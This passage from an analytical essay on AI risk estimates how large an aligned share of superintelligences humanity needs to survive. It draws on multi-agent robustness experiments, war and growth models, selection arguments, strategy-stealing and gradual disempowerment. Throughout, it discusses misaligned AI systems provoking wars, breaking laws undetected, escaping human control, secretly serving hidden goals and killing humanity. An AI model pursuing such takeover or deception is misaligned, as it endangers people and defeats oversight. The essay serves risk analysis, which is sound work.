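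A simple rule from the older theory fixed most of this. Each honest agent discarded the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there were hostile agents, before making its own. The groups now agreed almost every time, even when there were too many hostile agents for the theory to guarantee it. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that *some* opponent could defeat the group. The hostile agents in the experiment stayed near the extremes, where the filter removed them. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer opponent could hide among the honest proposals.

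Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found similar weaknesses in small Qwen models. When they added hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones, a single hostile agent made agreement collapse. The groups usually ran out of time instead of settling on a bad number. Groups without hostile agents were also unreliable, reaching agreement in 46.6% of runs with four agents and 33.3% with sixteen. In the larger of the two models, mentioning that hostile agents might be present cut success from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were. Aligned systems that had to watch for impostors might also agree less often.

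Groups can tolerate many more malicious members on other tasks. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven language-model agents kept functioning on school mathematics problems with as many as six malicious members, in most of the networks tested. Traditional agents failed completely once more than two or three were malicious. Tolerance is probably higher here than in the number game because an honest agent can work out a mathematics answer for itself, whereas the number game has no right answer apart from what the others choose. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse the right requests, the language-model groups did well only in well-connected networks.

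The threshold also depends on how a group combines its answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which several agents score each answer and the group uses the geometric median of the scores, a kind of average that outliers can't shift far. The system works as long as more than half of the scoring agents are honest.

The harm from faulty agents also depends on how the group is organized. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared three structures and found that faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directed two others that could consult each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures.

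*ResMAS* (2026) found that groups generally became more resilient as they gained agents and links, while Berdoz and colleagues found that larger groups had more trouble agreeing. These results are compatible because extra agents help when a group can use whichever answers are good, but get in the way when every member has to give the same answer. Human survival could resemble either case, depending on whether one successful protector is enough or the aligned systems have to act together.

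All of these experiments measure success at a task that the hostile agents can only disrupt. A collective-risk dilemma comes closer to survival, because in this game disaster strikes everyone unless the players contribute enough beforehand. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to study groups of language models. But the rules of the game set how much is enough, which is what we don't know about human survival.

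### What moves the threshold

These results count against treating one half as the default value for θ. A quarter of a group was enough to change a convention among people, agreement through unsigned messages requires more than two thirds of participants to be loyal, and some language-model populations gave way to a minority of 2% while others resisted more than 60%. The results don't show whether θ is above or below the 10% in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment.

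These results also show that the rules of interaction can move a threshold a long way even if no agent changes sides. Signing messages removes the one-third bound. Discarding extreme proposals took groups of the same language model from almost never agreeing to almost always agreeing, and moving committed agents from random positions to the best-connected ones cut the number required to a sixth. If θ is similarly sensitive, deciding how superintelligences can verify each other's messages and which of them occupy the central positions could help humanity survive as much as aligning more of them.

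## Is reaching the threshold once enough?

Humanity could reach the survival threshold and still be lost later. The aligned side might win a war that humans do not survive, or gradually fall behind rivals that grow faster. People might also lose their livelihoods to AI systems that never attack anyone.

### Dying in a war that the aligned side wins

Even with a large enough aligned share, humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of the long wars that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein fear. A single system saves humanity with probability *p*, the base rate of alignment. If a population of systems fails to save humanity only when a fatal war breaks out, the population is the better choice as long as the chance of such a war is below 1 − *p*. That limit is 90% if the base rate is 10%, and 20% if the base rate is 80%. The risk of war is therefore a much stronger argument for a single system if alignment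 is likely to succeed.

How dangerous a war is to bystanders depends partly on how evenly matched the two sides are. In a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War, each side destroys the other's forces at a rate proportional to its own strength. If the stronger side starts with a share *A* of all forces and the weaker side with *B*, and they fight until one is gone, then

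share of all forces destroyed = 1 − √(*A* − *B*),

and the length of the war is proportional to ln(1/(*A* − *B*)). Suppose, for illustration, that a war between sides with 90% and 10% of the power lasts a month, and that each month of war has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

| Split of power | Length of war | Forces destroyed | Chance that people live through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 1 month | 11% | 95% |
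| 75–25 | 3 months | 29% | 85% |
| 60–40 | 7 months | 55% | 69% |
| 51–49 | 18 months | 86% | 41% |

In this model, an aligned side with 51% of the power always wins, but people are more likely than not to die before it wins. The aligned side would need about 82% of the power to give people a 90% chance of living through the war. If both sides could rebuild as fast as they lost forces, an evenly matched war might never end.

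An even balance also gives both sides more reason to avoid war, since each would lose nearly everything. In the table, people are about twelve times as likely to die in a 51–49 war as in a 90–10 war. If the aligned side is stronger in both cases, the even balance is safer only if it makes war less than about a twelfth as likely. This comparison matters less if wars between superintelligences end almost at once, as they would if Herd is right about the advantage of striking first.

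### When aligned systems serve rival governments

Both sides in such a war could be aligned, since a system that would never let humanity die out might still serve one government against another. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) notes that the United States government treats leadership in AI as essential to its military dominance, and that China is spending heavily on AI research, partly for military ends. Jedlička also notes that some recent scenarios imagine a conflict between the two countries.

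This kind of war could happen even if every superintelligence were aligned. If each crisis between two such governments had a 5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten of them.

Fighting among aligned systems would also help the misaligned ones. Suppose aligned systems hold 60% of the power, divided equally between two rival governments, and misaligned systems hold the other 40%. If each government's systems lose half their power before making peace, the aligned share falls to 43%. The misaligned systems would then hold most of the power without having taken any risk, so they would have a reason to provoke the war.

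A system that simply obeyed its government would fight when told to, while one that put human survival first could refuse orders that endangered humanity. If its counterpart on the other side had the same priority, the two could restrain both governments. But few governments would want a weapon that might refuse to fight, especially if they suspected that the enemy's would obey.

### How selection could shrink the aligned share

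Peace would not guarantee that the aligned share lasts. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection would work against systems that care about people. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them to different uses, build new systems from old ones and copy whatever works best.

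Hendrycks expects the fastest-spreading systems to be selfish, meaning they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. One company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy it. Once AI systems design their own successors, many generations could pass within minutes. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

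The same pressure could continue after AI systems escape human control. Aligned systems would spend part of their resources on people, while others could put everything into making copies of themselves or into reaching distant resources first. Suppose, for illustration, that aligned systems start with 60% of all resources but their growth rate is 5 percentage points per period lower than that of the rest. With continuous growth, their share falls to 20% after about 36 periods and to 11% after 50. In general, a starting share *s* with a growth lag of *δ* falls to the threshold θ after

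*t* = (1/*δ*) × ln[*s*(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − *s*))] periods.

| Threshold θ | Periods until a 60% share falls to it | Periods until a 90% share falls to it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 72 |
| 10% | 52 | 88 |
| 5% | 67 | 103 |
| 1% | 100 | 136 |
| 0.1% | 146 | 182 |

A low threshold delays the failure but does not prevent it. Cutting the threshold by a factor of two hundred, from 20% to 0.1%, makes a 60% share last only about four times as long, 146 periods instead of 36. If a period is a month, 146 periods is only about twelve years. By contrast, an alignment tax that made the aligned systems 5% weaker once, without slowing their growth, would lower their share from 60% to about 59% and leave it there.

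The example therefore depends on the lag being permanent, which it may not be. Suppose the aligned systems have 60 units of resources, the others have 40, and both would grow by 10% per period if they used nothing to protect people. The aligned side uses 3 units per period for this. Its growth initially lags by 5 percentage points, as in the first example, but the lag shrinks towards zero as its resources grow. The aligned share then settles at about 43% instead of falling towards zero. This version is more realistic if people need a fixed amount of food, energy and land. A promise to give people a constant fraction of the aligned side's resources would make the lag permanent again.

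Values can also drift when aligned and misaligned systems grow at the same rate. Superintelligences would probably keep learning, partly from each other, and most random changes to a system that protects people would make it worse at protecting them. If 1% of aligned systems become misaligned in each period and 0.1% of misaligned ones become aligned, the aligned share ends up at about 9%, whatever it was at the start. Systems that exchanged parts of their minds directly, as bacteria exchange genes, could become aligned or misaligned even faster.

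Hendrycks cites Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster the more its members vary. In the growth example with the permanent lag, the aligned share falls by *δs*(1 − *s*) per period, which is 1.2 percentage points when the share is 60% but only 0.05 points when it is 99%. Starting with an almost entirely aligned population therefore leaves much more time to notice the problem. Building varied systems makes it less likely that they all fail together, but a mix of aligned and misaligned systems lets selection act faster.

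Hendrycks's argument applies better to the period when companies choose between AI systems than to a world of established superintelligences. A superintelligence could copy itself exactly and check that the copy had the same goals, which would leave less variation for selection to act on. It would still face the harder problem of passing its goals to a more capable successor. Selection also favours systems that spread, and spreading doesn't always require harming people. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

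### Could aligned systems copy their rivals?

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a reason to think the aligned side could keep its share. He considers the assumption that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources and help from aligned AI could use a matching one to gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, or useful for many purposes, as energy and computing power are.

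The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark is never a disadvantage.

Suppose misaligned systems with 1% of the world's resources find that they grow fastest by putting everything into factories and solar collectors. Aligned systems with the other 99% can do the same and decide later how to use the output. Both sides then grow equally fast, so the aligned share stays at 99%. In the growth example, this would make the lag zero.

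Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. A large alignment tax would leave people unable to match what an unaligned AI can do. People are also fragile, which makes the aligned side easier to threaten. Some people will care more about the present than about the distant future and will spend resources that a misaligned system would invest. Christiano thinks this would give misaligned systems a one-time advantage instead of a lasting one. In the comments he adds that people might hand resources to a misaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

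Another commenter, Wei Dai, argues that an AI that respects its users' wishes may also have to respect their mistakes, and that users may reject a complicated strategy because they can't understand it. A misaligned system would avoid these constraints because it has no users to satisfy. Christiano replies that the AI would follow the preferences its users would have on reflection, such as gaining influence while staying in control of it. Dai suspects that Christiano uses a narrow idea of what users want to argue that the AI would be safe, and a much broader one to argue that it could compete.

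Dai also suggests treating strategy-stealing more as a goal than an assumption, and Christiano agrees that the research goal needs a better name. For human survival, fragility seems to be the most serious exception. If the fastest way to grow is to cover the Earth with machinery until it is too hot to live on, an aligned system can't copy that strategy without defeating its own purpose. It could use the strategy elsewhere in the solar system, but might have to grow more slowly while most usable resources are still on Earth.

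### Would competition reward kindness?

Concern for others may have come from competition. Among animals that meet repeatedly, those that cooperate can often beat those that don't. Affection and anger at cheats plausibly evolved because they help groups hold together. Even fierce competition can leave many survivors. Many species of plankton live on much the same light and nutrients, partly because when one species becomes common, others benefit from specialising against it. Misaligned systems that became common could likewise face rivals adapted to exploit their weaknesses.

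AI systems might cooperate more easily than animals or people because they could exchange information much faster, remember every betrayal and perhaps inspect each other's goals. But cooperation usually evolves among parties that have something to offer each other and some power to punish cheating. Superintelligences might meet those conditions with each other but not with people, much as people cooperate extensively among themselves and still kill billions of animals for food every year.

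Selection for cooperation could therefore help people mainly through the aligned systems. Other superintelligences that valued these systems as partners would have a reason not to harm the people their partners cared about. Even this protection might not last. People follow general rules against stealing and killing partly because they can't work out exactly when breaking the rules would benefit them, and a superintelligence might be able to.

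### Fixing the shares by treaty

Aligned systems could try to fix the shares by agreement instead of outgrowing their rivals. Such agreements face the commitment problem that Fearon described, since a system that is gaining strength may later do better by breaking its promise. In "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs propose to solve this by jointly designing a new AI that will replace them both and enforce a peace treaty between the two countries. In the scenario's bad ending, both AIs are misaligned, and the new one secretly serves their goals and eventually kills humanity.

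A treaty-enforcing AI could stop selection and drift if it limited how fast every system could grow and checked that none of them changed its goals for the worse. But it would have to be stronger than any other system, which brings back the risk of relying on a single one. The parties would negotiate its goals, though, so an aligned party with enough power could insist that it protect people.

In the growth example, misaligned systems start with 40% of all resources and can expect to hold 80% after 36 periods. They would gain by delaying any treaty that fixed shares at their current level, unless they feared a war would come first. The aligned side would therefore need to insist on a treaty early, while it could still penalize anyone who refused.

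Governments could also try to slow the race before superintelligence arrives. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a July 2026 report recommends a deal among all major world powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. That would give people more time to align systems and agree on rules, but it wouldn't remove the competitive pressures Hendrycks describes unless the rules lasted.

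### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if each AI system did what it was asked. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need human participation. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Businesses sell people coffee because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do.

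If AI systems replaced people in all these roles, those protections would weaken. Nobody would have to plan this, because a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and a state that did the same would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

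They also doubt that one institution could make up for the failure of another. For example, if a government taxed the profits from AI to pay everyone an income, people would rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as today or richer but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because supply chains for human goods disappear.

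Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of income falls from 60% to 0.1%. Their total income still rises by about two thirds. But if the price of food rises tenfold relative to other goods, that income buys only about a sixth as much food as before. A shrinking share of income therefore does not by itself show that people would starve. The outcome depends on whether they compete with AI systems for the things they need to live.

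*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out a similar path, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction". They quote a much bolder forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of those cases. Kulveit and colleagues' own argument does not depend on his judgement.

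### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that accounts like this one leave out how people would respond. They include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, and the societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is happening as well as to what is happening. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly provoke movements and political conflict long before the loss was complete.

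Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. They also expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make protest less effective. This only partly answers the objection, because most of these obstacles would take time to develop, so strikes, elections and refusals to follow orders would still work early on. The outcome would depend largely on whether people became alarmed before they lost these means of resisting. Jedlička's point is also only partly reassuring, since major conflict over AI could itself kill many people or lead governments to rely on AI even more.

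People might also keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that run the AI systems. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is evidence that owners can lose control, but weaker evidence that they can die as a result, because the aristocrats didn't starve.

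### Survival or only control?

Whether gradual disempowerment threatens survival depends on what the AI systems are aligned to. The systems Kulveit and colleagues describe carry out the tasks that people and institutions give them. An AI that efficiently buys farmland for data centres is aligned in that sense, even if thousands of similar purchases leave people without food. It is not aligned in the narrower sense that matters for survival, so the aligned share could be zero even if every AI did as it was told.

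Enough systems aligned in the narrower sense should be able to prevent starvation. If property rights held, they could do it by buying what people need. Suppose everything people need costs 0.1% of the world's output. Systems with 1% of the world's income could pay for it with a tenth of their income. If competition for land and energy raised the cost tenfold, they would have to spend all their income, so even this threshold could rise over time.

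People would then be alive without being in charge, which is a catastrophe by Carlsmith's standard but not necessarily by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's. But control also affects how long people survive. If the guardians' share of resources began to shrink or the guardians' values began to drift, people without influence might not find out, and could do little about it if they did.
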